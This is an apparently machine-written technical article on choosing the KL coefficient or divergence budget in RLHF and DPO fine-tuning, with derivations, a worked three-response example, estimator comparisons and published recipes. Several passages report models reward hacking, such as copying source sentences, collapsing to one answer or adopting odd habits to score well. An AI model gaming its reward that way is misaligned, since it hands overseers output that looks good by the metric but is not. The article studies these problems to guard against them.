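# How KL coefficients and divergence budgets are chosen in language-model fine-tuning

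## What the KL penalty does and what it means to choose it

A language model gives a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a scoring rule gives each one a number, called the reward, and an update raises the probability of high-scoring responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from a check, such as a unit test or a comparison with the known answer to a mathematics problem.

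With either kind of reward, developers often subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting version. They usually measure that movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and they have to choose how much weight to give the penalty. Researchers commonly justify the penalty as a guard against models exploiting flaws in their reward. This raises the question of how developers choose the weight, and whether anyone has derived it from a limit on harm or checked it against one.

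### The objective and its optimum

Call the model in training the policy, π, and write π(y) for the probability it gives to response y. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen model, usually a copy from the start of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, training aims to maximize

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where r(y) is the reward, E averages over the policy's own responses, and β is the KL coefficient. The divergence is another average over the same responses:

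KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log π(y) − log π_ref(y)]

The density ratio, π(y)/π_ref(y), is how many times more likely a response has become, and KL is the average logarithm of this ratio. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces the coefficient β by explaining that a larger value keeps the model closer to its starting point but leaves less room to pursue reward.

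Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single response with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. If the reward is flawed, the top-scoring response may also be one that scores well by mistake. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, gives that danger as a reason for the penalty.

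The policy that maximizes the whole objective has a closed form. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing model outputs, sets out the derivation step by step. Add a multiplier λ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, differentiate with respect to π(y), and set the result to zero:

r(y) − β·(log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging, the log density ratio of each response equals r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for all responses. Exponentiate, and choose the constant so that the probabilities sum to one:

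π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

For any β above zero the objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(reward/β), then divides by Z so that the probabilities sum to one. If one response's reward is one unit higher than another's, the ratio of their probabilities is e^(1/β) times what it was under the reference, whatever the responses contain. A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy, because the resulting change in Z cancels it.

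In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert rearranges the same algebra so that the objective becomes a constant minus β·KL(π‖π*). Maximizing the penalized reward therefore means approaching π*. How close a real training run gets is a separate question, discussed below.

Korbak and his co-authors interpret the formula as Bayesian updating. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π* is the posterior. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) restates this as a generalized Bayes update and notes that it holds for both human-preference and verifiable rewards. This interpretation explains the form of the penalty but doesn't determine the value of β. In the appendix where Korbak and his co-authors derive the equivalence, they set β to 1 and remark that other values can be folded into the reward. They concede in their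 limitations section that the Bayesian view so far offers "limited guidance" on hyperparameters.

### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The table gives their reference probabilities and rewards, and the optimal policy at two values of β.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.669 | 0.161 |
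| B | 0.09 | 1 | 0.182 | 0.119 |
| C | 0.01 | 3 | 0.149 | 0.721 |
| KL from reference | 0 | – | 0.33 nats | 2.84 nats |

At β = 1, the weights before normalizing are 0.90, 0.09·e ≈ 0.245 and 0.01·e³ ≈ 0.201. Dividing them by their sum, Z ≈ 1.346, gives the probabilities in that column. Halving β to 0.5 raises response C from about 15 times its reference probability to 72 times, and the divergence grows more than eightfold. Response B's probability is about double its reference value at β = 1, but falls most of the way back at β = 0.5 as C overtakes it.

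*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formula that extends the pattern to any behaviour one can score. Let g(y) be 1 when a response shows the behaviour and 0 when it does not. The behaviour's frequency changes by Cov(g, exp(r/β))/Z between the reference policy and the optimum, where the covariance is taken over the reference policy's responses. The behaviour becomes more common if the covariance is positive and less common if it is negative. For C at β = 1, the formula gives a rise of about 0.139, which matches the table, and it would give the same rise if C were a harmful response with the same reward.

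### A coefficient and a budget state the same limit

A developer could cap the divergence instead of weighing it against the reward, by maximizing E[r(y)] subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ Δ, where Δ is a divergence budget. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows that this problem has a unique solution, which is again the reference policy reweighted by exponentiated reward. The reweighting is just strong enough to make the divergence equal Δ. In the three-response example, a budget of 1 nat corresponds to β ≈ 0.73.

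β is the Lagrange multiplier for the limit on divergence. Each β yields some divergence, and imposing that divergence as a budget would give the same policy. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves this correspondence for a closely related KL constraint, including the edge cases. If the unpenalized optimum already meets the budget, the multiplier is zero. In the example, putting all probability on C gives a divergence of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, so a budget of 5 nats has no effect. Enforcing a budget of zero generally requires an infinite β.

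At the optimum, the multiplier β is the extra reward per nat that a slightly larger budget would bring. Choosing a coefficient therefore sets this rate and lets training determine the divergence, while choosing a budget does the reverse. Someone worried about how far a model might drift would presumably find a budget easier to reason about, but it is no better than a coefficient at indicating how harmful that drift would be.

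In theory, the budget determines much about the resulting policy even if the training algorithm is imperfect. Yang and colleagues prove that any policy that stays within the budget and comes within ε of the best achievable reward lies within ε/β nats of the optimal policy (in the notation used here). The guarantee weakens as β shrinks and the policy moves further from the reference model.

The equivalence between β and a divergence budget holds exactly for a single prompt. Over many prompts, one shared β corresponds to a budget on the average divergence. The policy will move far on prompts where the reward varies a lot and hardly at all on others, so an average of 3 nats could mean 30 nats on a tenth of the prompts and none on the rest. Capping the divergence on each prompt separately would require a different β for each.

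A developer still can't calculate the divergence in advance, because that requires Z, which sums over every response the reference could produce, including very rare ones. In the example at β = 0.5, lowering the reference probability of C from 0.01 to 0.0001 and giving the difference to A reduces the optimal divergence from 2.84 nats to 0.49. For a real model, nobody knows the probabilities and rewards of such rare responses before the run. Training also doesn't reach the optimum exactly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of RLHF to language models at OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different divergences.

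### Why β has no meaning without the reward's scale

Doubling every reward in the example, to 0, 2 and 6, while keeping β at 1 gives exactly the optimal policy in the β = 0.5 column, because the formula contains the reward and the coefficient only as the ratio r/β. A value of β therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the reward.

*Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024), a study that fine-tunes language models to predict how people read, compared coefficients of 0, 5, 50 and 500. The nonzero values are far larger than those usual in RLHF because the authors chose them to suit the study's reward, a negative mean squared error of large magnitude. Ziegler and colleagues instead adjusted the reward, normalizing their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's responses.

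*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that dividing rewards by their standard deviation, σ, amounts to rescaling β. A run with normalized reward and coefficient β has the same optimum as a run with raw reward and coefficient β·σ. Some algorithms normalize separately for each prompt. The best known is GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores them against one another. With a right-or-wrong reward, σ is 0.5 on a problem the model solves half the time and about 0.1 on one it solves once in a hundred attempts. Relative to the raw reward, the same nominal β is therefore roughly five times weaker on the harder problem.

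Papers also define the coefficient differently, so values from different papers have to be converted before they are compared. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares human with AI-generated feedback, gives the KL term a weight w between 0 and 1 and the reward a weight of 1 − w, so the equivalent β is w/(1 − w). The sycophancy paper quoted above writes the optimum with exp(βr), so a larger β means a weaker penalty.

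Some developers periodically replace the reference π_ref with the current policy and continue training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) observes that, if each stage converges, the policy after i stages is the optimum for a coefficient of β/i against the original reference. In the three-response example, two stages at β = 1 end at the β = 0.5 policy. The divergence from the current reference would be 0.33 nats at the end of the first stage and about 0.85 at the end of the second, while the final divergence from the original model is 2.84. A log that records only the divergence from the latest reference therefore understates the total, and summing the divergences from each stage does not recover it. In that paper's experiments, lowering β on the matching schedule without resets did better than a fixed β but not as well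 as resetting, so two procedures with the same theoretical optimum can still produce different policies.

### Units, response length and estimation

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms and in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. The two optima in the table are 0.48 and 4.1 bits from the reference. Lambert's companion notes, *Q&A 2*, describe KL(P‖Q) as the average extra code length needed to encode data from P with a code built for Q, and point out that it is not a symmetric distance. Some authors also use bits to express how strongly any process has optimized something.

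Readers are more often confused about whether a KL figure refers to a token or to a whole response. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log density ratio of the response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) states that when training doesn't discount later tokens, which is the normal setting for language models, penalizing the divergence at each token is the same as penalizing it over the full response. For an idealized model whose tokens are independent, Yang and his co-authors get response KL = length × per-token KL.

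Even 0.01 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over a 2,000-token response. That is an average log density ratio of 20, which corresponds to a factor of several hundred million. The effect of the coefficient also depends on whether the divergence is summed or averaged over tokens. For a 500-token response, a β of 0.1 on the summed divergence is equivalent to a β of 50 on the per-token average.

Developers estimate KL from samples because they can't sum over all possible responses. They draw responses from the policy, compute each one's log-probability under both the policy and the reference model, and subtract. The difference for a single sample, log π(y) − log π_ref(y), is called k1. It is correct on average but noisy, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that the estimate can be negative, although the true divergence never is. In the example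 at β = 1, two in three samples are response A, for which k1 is −0.30. Response C is sampled only occasionally and contributes +2.70, so a small batch that misses it gives a negative estimate. The paper's remedy is a Rao–Blackwellized estimator, which replaces part of the sampling noise with an exact conditional average.

*Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) popularized two other substitutes. Both use the ratio δ = π_ref(y)/π(y). The first, k2 = ½(log δ)², is slightly biased but much less noisy, and the second, k3 = δ − 1 − log δ, is unbiased and never negative. Liu, Liu and colleagues (*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, 2025) caution that k3 can have infinite variance when the two models differ a lot in their tails.

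The choice of estimator and where it is applied affect how strongly a given β pulls the policy toward the reference during training, though the choice of estimator matters little for monitoring the divergence. Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward, as implementations of PPO (proximal policy optimization, the standard algorithm of early RLHF) do with k1, or add it to the loss and differentiate through it, as GRPO does with k3. Liu and colleagues derive how each option affects the gradient. With k1 in the reward, the pull toward the reference on each response is proportional to log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], which is correct. With k1 in the loss, the penalty's gradient averages to zero, so there is no regularization at any β. With k3 in the loss, the pull is 1 − π_ref(y)/π(y), which agrees with the correct one only when the policy is near the reference.

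Put response C into those two expressions. When C is 15 times likelier than at the start, the correct pull is 2.7 and the k3 version is 0.93. At 72 times, the figures are 4.3 and 0.99. The k3 pull can never exceed 1 however much likelier a response becomes, which is awkward for anyone counting on the penalty to restrain large increases. (GRPO applies it at each token, so the ratios there are token ratios.)

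*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested the combinations by training two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on competition mathematics with β between 0.05 and 1. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every value. With k1 in the loss, Qwen became unstable at 0.3 and 1, and at the two smaller values it performed about as well as with no penalty. Only k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss trained stably throughout, and k1 in the reward gave the better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen solved 64.0% of one test set with k1 in the reward and 61.3% with k3 in the loss. Both models are small and were trained on only one task, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to other settings. The zero average gradient of k1 in the loss does carry over, because it follows from algebra, at least when the model trains on its own fresh samples.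 Readers therefore can't tell how strong a penalty was from a reported β = 0.1 unless they also know the estimator and whether it was in the reward or the loss.

### Reasons for choosing a value

A developer may settle on a particular β or budget for several reasons, and published accounts often run them together.

The oldest reason for the KL penalty is to preserve output quality. Ziegler's team asked people to judge only the style of a text and relied on the KL term to keep it coherent and on topic, so the penalty was part of the definition of the task. They also wanted to keep the policy where the reward model was valid. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* gives reward hacking as its reason for the penalty, but it uses the term for text that scores highly and reads as low-quality or unnatural, so its concern is also output quality.

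Another reason to use a KL penalty is to keep training stable. Shah and colleagues found that training was unstable when a model learned from samples produced by an older version of itself, and that a small penalty steadied it. Lambert describes practitioners watching the KL curve during training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

One reason to control divergence is purely experimental. Runs with the same β but different seeds can end at different divergences, which makes their rewards hard to compare. Ziegler's team introduced a target divergence to fix this.

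A developer may also want the model to keep abilities it already has. According to Lambert's lecture, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that how much a model forgets earlier tasks closely follows its divergence from the reference model, with an R² of 0.96. They measured KL(π_ref‖π), which is the opposite direction from the usual penalty, and used data from the new task, so the result does not translate directly into a value for that penalty.

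Safety is the remaining reason, and here the word covers claims of very different strength. It helps to separate three grades.

The strongest is a value derived from a limit on harm, where someone states how much harm is tolerable and calculates β or the budget from that. This is easy in the three-response example. Suppose C is harmful and the developer will accept it in at most 5% of responses. The formula for the optimum then requires a β of at least about 1.75, or equivalently a divergence of at most about 0.06 nats. This calculation depends on knowing which response is harmful, how likely it was under the reference, and how the reward scored it. Developers of real models seldom know any of these for the harms that worry them most. Such a limit can also be expressed without a coefficient. For requirements such as never cursing, Korbak et al. describe a target that gives offending responses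 zero probability and keeps the relative probabilities of all others. Removing C that way moves the policy only 0.01 nats from the reference.

The next kind of value is selected by a safety measurement. The developer trains at several values of β, measures something such as the rate of harmful answers or the success of attacks, and chooses β based on the results, perhaps by keeping the smallest value that passes. No theory links β to the harm, and the choice is only as good as the test. Still, the developer would have chosen a different value if the result had been unsafe.

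In the weakest grade, safety is only the stated motive. A paper explains that the penalty prevents reward hacking or overoptimization (the stage at which the training reward still rises while a more trusted measure of quality falls), but its authors pick β by benchmark score, by convention, or without giving a reason. *A Comedy of Estimators* would fall here even if overoptimization counted as a safety problem, because it lists preventing overoptimization among the penalty's purposes but compares values of β by accuracy in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology.

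## Fixed coefficients in published training recipes

The simplest way to set β is to pick a value before training and keep it fixed. Each candidate value needs a separate training run, so researchers tend to try only a few and usually choose among them by a measure of general quality.

### Early values, 2019 to 2022

Ziegler and colleagues used fixed KL coefficients for their two summarization tasks, 0.1 for CNN and Daily Mail news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Where they report these values, they don't explain either one or why they differ. For two other tasks, they used a controller that adjusted the coefficient to bring the divergence toward a target, a method covered in the next section.

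Ziegler's team normalized the reward to a variance of 1, so the formula for the optimum shows how much the two coefficients differ in effect. If two summaries' rewards are one standard deviation apart, the better one gains 1/β nats of log-probability relative to the other at the optimum, which is 10 nats at β = 0.1 (news) and 33 nats at β = 0.03 (Reddit). The references also differed, because the team divided the starting model's logits (the raw scores behind its token probabilities) by 0.5 for news and by 0.7 for Reddit. Dividing by the smaller number makes unlikely words even less likely, so unusual wording adds more divergence on the news task. The larger β and the sharper reference therefore both made the penalty stronger for news.

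Neither value prevented the models from copying, a failure the team noticed afterwards. The models trained on 60,000 human labels copied whole sentences from the source 98% of the time on news and 71% on Reddit, and labelers preferred their summaries to ones written by people. Ziegler's team suspected that some labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The starting model already copied some of the time, so copying more often probably added little divergence.

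The best-documented early choice was for InstructGPT, a series of models that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the KL coefficient β to 0.02 for all three model sizes, from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters. They used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three, so the reward's scale did not change with policy size. In an appendix, they plot human ratings against β. Ratings were poor at 0 and 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02.

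Harm may have affected those ratings. In their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness on most tasks. If the labelers who judged the β sweep had the same instructions, a harmful answer would have lowered the score. But the score is an average, mostly over ordinary customer requests. Labelers marked only about 7% of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive. A coefficient that allowed rare but serious failures could still have scored highest.

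The InstructGPT team also tried raising β to reverse the drop in standard benchmark scores that RLHF had caused, including on the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. Using the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they raised β in steps up to 2.0, a hundred times the default, with the original pretrained GPT-3 as the reference. The benchmark losses remained, and the reward on validation prompts fell sharply. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates did help.

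One likely explanation is that the penalty covers only the policy's responses to its training prompts, which here were customer requests, so it doesn't directly limit what the model does with a reading-comprehension passage. Part of the loss also came before reinforcement learning began. On SQuAD without worked examples, the smallest GPT-3 scored 52.0 and its supervised fine-tuned version scored 36.9. The same gap in coverage could keep β from limiting harmful drift, since the prompts that bring out the harm may be absent from the training set.

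Some developers used coefficients much lower than 0.02. In 2022, one conversational assistant was trained with a coefficient of 0.001. Its divergence usually stayed below 100 nats during training, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. Reward models typically score responses in log odds, where a difference of 0.1 moves the predicted preference from 50% to 52.5%. Such a penalty probably has little effect for most of a run and may be unnecessary.

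### Two later sweeps

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) report a more systematic search in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They fine-tuned Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and kept β fixed during each run. They note that most recent implementations, including those for InstructGPT and Meta's Llama 2, have dropped the original PPO algorithm's adaptive controller. One of their PPO runs took three days on 256 of Google's TPU chips.

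In one experiment that tried β at 0.01, 0.025, 0.0325 and 0.05, the best value depended on the reward model. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance dropped a lot as β shrank, and the researchers settled on 0.05. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the policy did better at a lower coefficient, and they used 0.0325. They attribute this to larger reward models being harder to overoptimize, which lets the policy safely move further from the reference model.

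That explanation is plausible and fits earlier work that Ivison and colleagues cite, but the sweep is also consistent with another. They did not normalize their rewards. If the larger reward model's scores were about 35% less spread out, lowering β from 0.05 to 0.0325 would keep the penalty about as strong relative to the reward, and robustness would not be needed to explain the lower value. They acknowledge that reward models can differ a lot in output range and say that their PPO runs were robust to this, which weakens the alternative without ruling it out. The highest value they list is 0.05, so the best coefficient for the smaller reward model could be higher still.

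The best β depended as much on the benchmark as on the reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline, the lowest β in the sweep gave the highest win rate. Ivison's team point out that their reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, so optimizing harder against them produces answers that GPT-4 rates highly. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy fell at low β. A developer who tested only on AlpacaEval 2 would have chosen the weakest penalty and missed this drop in accuracy.

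To avoid this, they judged each setting on eleven benchmarks in six categories. The safety category has two tests: ToxiGen, which measures how often a model produces toxic text about particular groups, and XSTest, which measures whether it refuses unsafe requests while still answering harmless ones that look similar. So a safety measurement influenced the choice of β, unlike in most published searches, but a setting did not have to meet a safety threshold. In a plain average of six categories, a five-point loss on safety is offset if each of the other five gains one point.

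In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) chose their KL coefficient by looking at the variety of the model's answers. Instead of using PPO, they sample a batch of responses to a prompt (16, for example), select the best one with a reward model, and train the model to imitate it, with a KL penalty added to the loss. They swept the coefficient from 0 to 0.5, with five random seeds per setting, starting from both LLaMA-7B and an instruction-tuned version of it.

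With no KL penalty, the reward was highest but the model gave nearly the same answer to everything. Similarity between pairs of answers was measured with METEOR, a score normally used to compare machine translations with reference translations. At a coefficient of 0.35, the reward was slightly lower and the answers stayed about as varied as the original model's. Starting from the instruction-tuned model widened the range of coefficients that gave both high reward and variety.

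Mukobi and colleagues treat this collapse as a form of reward hacking. Some of their models showed habits such as apologizing needlessly, offering irrelevant platitudes and claiming to belong to a technology company's support team. Their sweep therefore does test β against reward hacking, but only narrowly, since a model can give varied answers that are all harmful. They also ran safety benchmarks and found little difference between most of the models, but those runs compared training methods, not values of β.

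Their penalty also reverses the usual direction. It uses KL(π_ref‖π), which averages over the reference's responses, so it mainly penalizes the policy for giving low probability to the reference's common answers. This suits a team that wants to preserve variety, but it is less suited to catching a rare response that has become common. In the three-response example from the previous section, the optimum at β = 0.5, where the rare response C dominates, is 2.84 nats from the reference in the usual direction but only 1.48 in this one.

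Mukobi's team also trained models with PPO for comparison, which took months of tuning and hundreds of runs. In one set of hyperparameter sweeps, 37% of the PPO runs diverged and only 15% increased their reward. The team mainly tuned β, the batch size and the learning rate, so the failures can't be attributed to β alone. When so many runs fail, a team may well settle for the first coefficient that trains properly.

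### Comparing the values

| Recipe | β | Values compared | What decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, news | 0.1 | none given | no reason given with the value |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit | 0.03 | none given | no reason given with the value |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 0.02 | 0 to 2 | human ratings of quality |
| Ivison and colleagues, 13B reward model | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.05 | average of 11 benchmarks |
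| Ivison and colleagues, 70B reward model | 0.0325 | 0.01 to 0.05 | average of 11 benchmarks |
| Mukobi and colleagues | 0.35 | 0 to 0.5 | reward and variety of answers |

A larger β in the table does not necessarily mean a stronger penalty, because the penalty's strength also depends on the reward's scale. In Ziegler's recipe, one unit of reward is one standard deviation. In Ivison's, it is one unit of log odds, so a response that scores one unit higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. SuperHF's 0.35, in the last row, weights the penalty against an imitation loss instead of a reward.

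Shared code has the same problem. Ivison's team compared their PPO implementation with four other open ones. Three of the four normalize rewards, but AlpacaFarm and the team's own implementation do not. A developer who copies a coefficient from one of these codebases into another changes the strength of the penalty by an unmeasured factor.

β may not be the only limit on how far the model moves in these runs. At β = 0.05, if one response's reward is one unit higher than another's, the ratio of their probabilities should end up e^20, or about 485 million, times what it was at the start. Training almost certainly stops long before that point. If so, the learning rate and the number of updates also affect how far the model moves.

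A developer who reuses a published coefficient but trains for longer may get a much larger divergence than the original recipe produced. In two studies, the model kept changing while β stayed the same. When Ouyang's team trained their smallest model for twice as long with the default settings, its SQuAD and DROP scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. Ivison's team found that training for more than one pass over the prompts brought no improvement and sometimes made the run collapse.

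### What β does in direct preference optimization

Many developers now skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons between pairs of responses. DPO also has a coefficient called β, and it comes from the same objective. To see how, take the formula for the optimal policy and solve it for the reward:

r(y) = β·log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β·log Z

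The usual model of human choice, named after Bradley and Terry, gives the probability that someone prefers one response to another as σ(difference in reward), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). When one reward is subtracted from the other, the unknown Z cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of π* gives the DPO loss for a pair with a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r:

−log σ(β·gap), where gap = log[π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c)] − log[π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r)]

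The gap is how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response y_c relative to the rejected response y_r, measured in nats. β converts this gap into a predicted probability of preference. If people choose y_c over y_r 75% of the time, the loss is lowest when β·gap = ln 3 ≈ 1.1, so the gap should be 11 nats at β = 0.1 and 110 nats at β = 0.01.

However, preference datasets often contain only one label per pair, which records that y_c won but gives the model no preference rate, such as 75%, to match. For a single pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever the value of β, so in practice the model keeps moving until the developer stops training.

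This loss has no term that measures or limits the KL divergence. Its equivalence with the penalized objective holds at the optimum and requires comparisons that cover all the responses the model might give. Real datasets cover very few. In the three-response example, suppose people compare only A and B and prefer B 75% of the time, and β is 0.1. The loss is lowest when B has become 3^10, or about 59,000, times more likely relative to A. One policy that satisfies this gives B 99% of the probability and leaves C at 1%. It is 2.4 nats from the reference. Another gives C 99% and divides the rest between A and B in the required ratio. It is 4.5 nats from the reference and has exactly the same loss. If C is the harmful response, the coefficient does not prevent the second policy. The model's starting point and architecture will make some outcomes more likely than others, but β does not control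 which.

The DPO coefficient in Ivison's study came from earlier recipes. Tunstall and colleagues had suggested a β of 0.01 with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the developers of Tülu 2 had adopted that combination. Ivison's team tried β values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 in pilot runs, along with three learning rates. The earlier combination performed best, which gave the inherited value some support.

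The team then used DPO to train the same model on 14 different preference datasets. The model's average safety score was 91.8 before this training. Afterwards it ranged from 93.1, with datasets including Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, down to 58.1, with votes collected in 2024 by Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots. Ivison's team infer that these volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. They describe one set of DPO hyperparameters for the study, so the safety score apparently varied this much with β fixed at 0.01.

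### Varying β by batch or by example

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* that one β should not apply to every comparison in a DPO dataset, and they compare three alternatives. TR-DPO leaves β unchanged and updates the reference model during training, while the other two change β.

β-DPO, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, adjusts the coefficient for each batch. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the rule looks at the implicit reward margin, which is β times the gap defined above. A large margin is supposed to indicate a pair whose responses differ widely in quality and have little left to teach. The rule raises β for such pairs to keep the policy close to the reference.

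Lee's own method, ε-DPO, sets β separately for each pair. It estimates how the policy would treat the pair if β were slightly lower, at β/(1 + ε), or slightly higher, at β/(1 − ε), for a small ε. Training new models at these values would take far too much compute, so the method approximates them by mixing the logits of the current policy and the reference, which DPO already computes. It uses (1 + ε) times the policy's logits minus ε times the reference's for the lower β, and (1 − ε) times the policy's plus ε times the reference's for the higher one.

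It then compares how strongly the three versions favour the chosen response. If the preference grows steadily as β falls, the pair gets the lower value, and if it grows steadily as β rises, the pair gets the higher one. Otherwise, the pair keeps the current β. After each update, the batch average becomes the new starting value, so β can drift during training without a preset target.

The two methods tend to move β in opposite directions. β-DPO raises it for pairs with large margins, while Lee's team found that ε-DPO raises it for pairs with small margins, where the model does not yet clearly separate the better response from the worse one. Both papers report better results than with a constant β. On AlpacaEval 2, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached a length-corrected win rate of 40.3% with ordinary DPO, 43.4% with β-DPO and 46.4% with ε-DPO. The first two figures come from other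 teams' reports, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gain.

Opposite rules can both help, possibly because β has two effects in DPO. It sets how far the policy should move, and it scales the gradient, so raising β for a confusing pair makes the model learn more from it. Lee's team give this second effect as part of their explanation for ε-DPO. A higher β in DPO therefore doesn't necessarily mean more cautious training.

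Lee and colleagues trained Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons with β at 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. After training, they plotted each model's KL divergence against its win rate, which is how often an automatic judge preferred its answers to the ones people had chosen in the dataset. ε-DPO reached a higher best win rate than DPO, and a higher win rate than TR-DPO at the same divergence. Half of the data concerned harmlessness, but the plot combines all the data into one win rate, so it doesn't show which β produced the fewest harmful answers. Lee and colleagues describe ε-DPO as a general-purpose method that is not tailored to safety and may need further safeguards in use.

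## Target divergences and adaptive controllers

With a fixed β, developers find out how far the model has moved only by training it. With an adaptive controller, the developer sets a target divergence, and a rule raises or lowers β during training until the measured divergence is close to the target. Unlike a coefficient, a target doesn't depend on the reward's scale. If every reward doubled, the controller would eventually settle on about twice the β and the same divergence. The developer still has to choose the target and which earlier version of the model to measure from.

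### Total drift and the size of one update

Training code can measure KL from the frozen reference model, which gives the total drift since reinforcement learning began, or from the policy just before the latest update, which gives the size of that update.

Limiting the size of each update does little to limit the total divergence from the starting model. For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the change in the model's weights. If ten updates of 0.02 nats all push in the same direction, the model ends up about 2 nats from where it started, 100 times the divergence of a single update. If the ten directions are unrelated, the total is closer to 0.2 nats. The per-update and total divergence often both appear as "KL" in training logs. The current *PPO Trainer* page in the manual for Hugging Face's widely used TRL library lists them as separate metrics and warns that they are not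 the same.

The first adaptive penalty in PPO controlled the size of each update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, were trying to simplify an older algorithm, TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which puts a hard limit on every update. They explain that TRPO uses a limit because it is hard to find one β that suits different problems, or even one that suits a single problem from start to finish. In their rule, β doubles for the next update if the last one moved the policy more than 1.5 times the target, and halves if it moved less than the target divided by 1.5. They chose the factors 1.5 and 2 by rule of thumb and found that the results weren't very sensitive to them. (They measured KL from the old policy to the new one, the reverse of the usual direction, which makes little difference for such small steps.)

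*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) compared three target divergences on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, targets of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 scored 0.68, 0.74 and 0.71. Fixed KL coefficients (β) between 0.3 and 10 scored from 0.62 to 0.72, so adapting β gained almost nothing over the best fixed value. Clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, in one update, scored 0.82 and became the standard form of PPO. The adaptive rule, which doubles or halves β when the divergence is too far from its target, is still used occasionally. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) applies it with a target of 0.02 and keeps β between 0.01 and 5.

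A typical RLHF run with PPO uses clipping to limit how much each update changes the model, and a KL penalty to limit total drift from the reference model, which clipping does not restrain.

### Ziegler's controller

Ziegler and colleagues built a controller for total drift. After each batch, it measures the divergence from the reference and computes

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

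new β = β·(1 + 0.1·error)

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 12. The relative error is 1, which the rule caps at 0.2, so β grows by 2%. If the divergence stayed at 12 nats, β would double in about 35 updates. β grows by the same 2% at any divergence of 7.2 nats or more. Closer to the target, the change in β is proportional to the error, so at 6.6 nats β grows by 1%.

On the tasks that used the controller, Ziegler's team trained on 2 million samples in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 updates. The controller could therefore double β in less than 2% of a run and move it to almost any value over a whole run.

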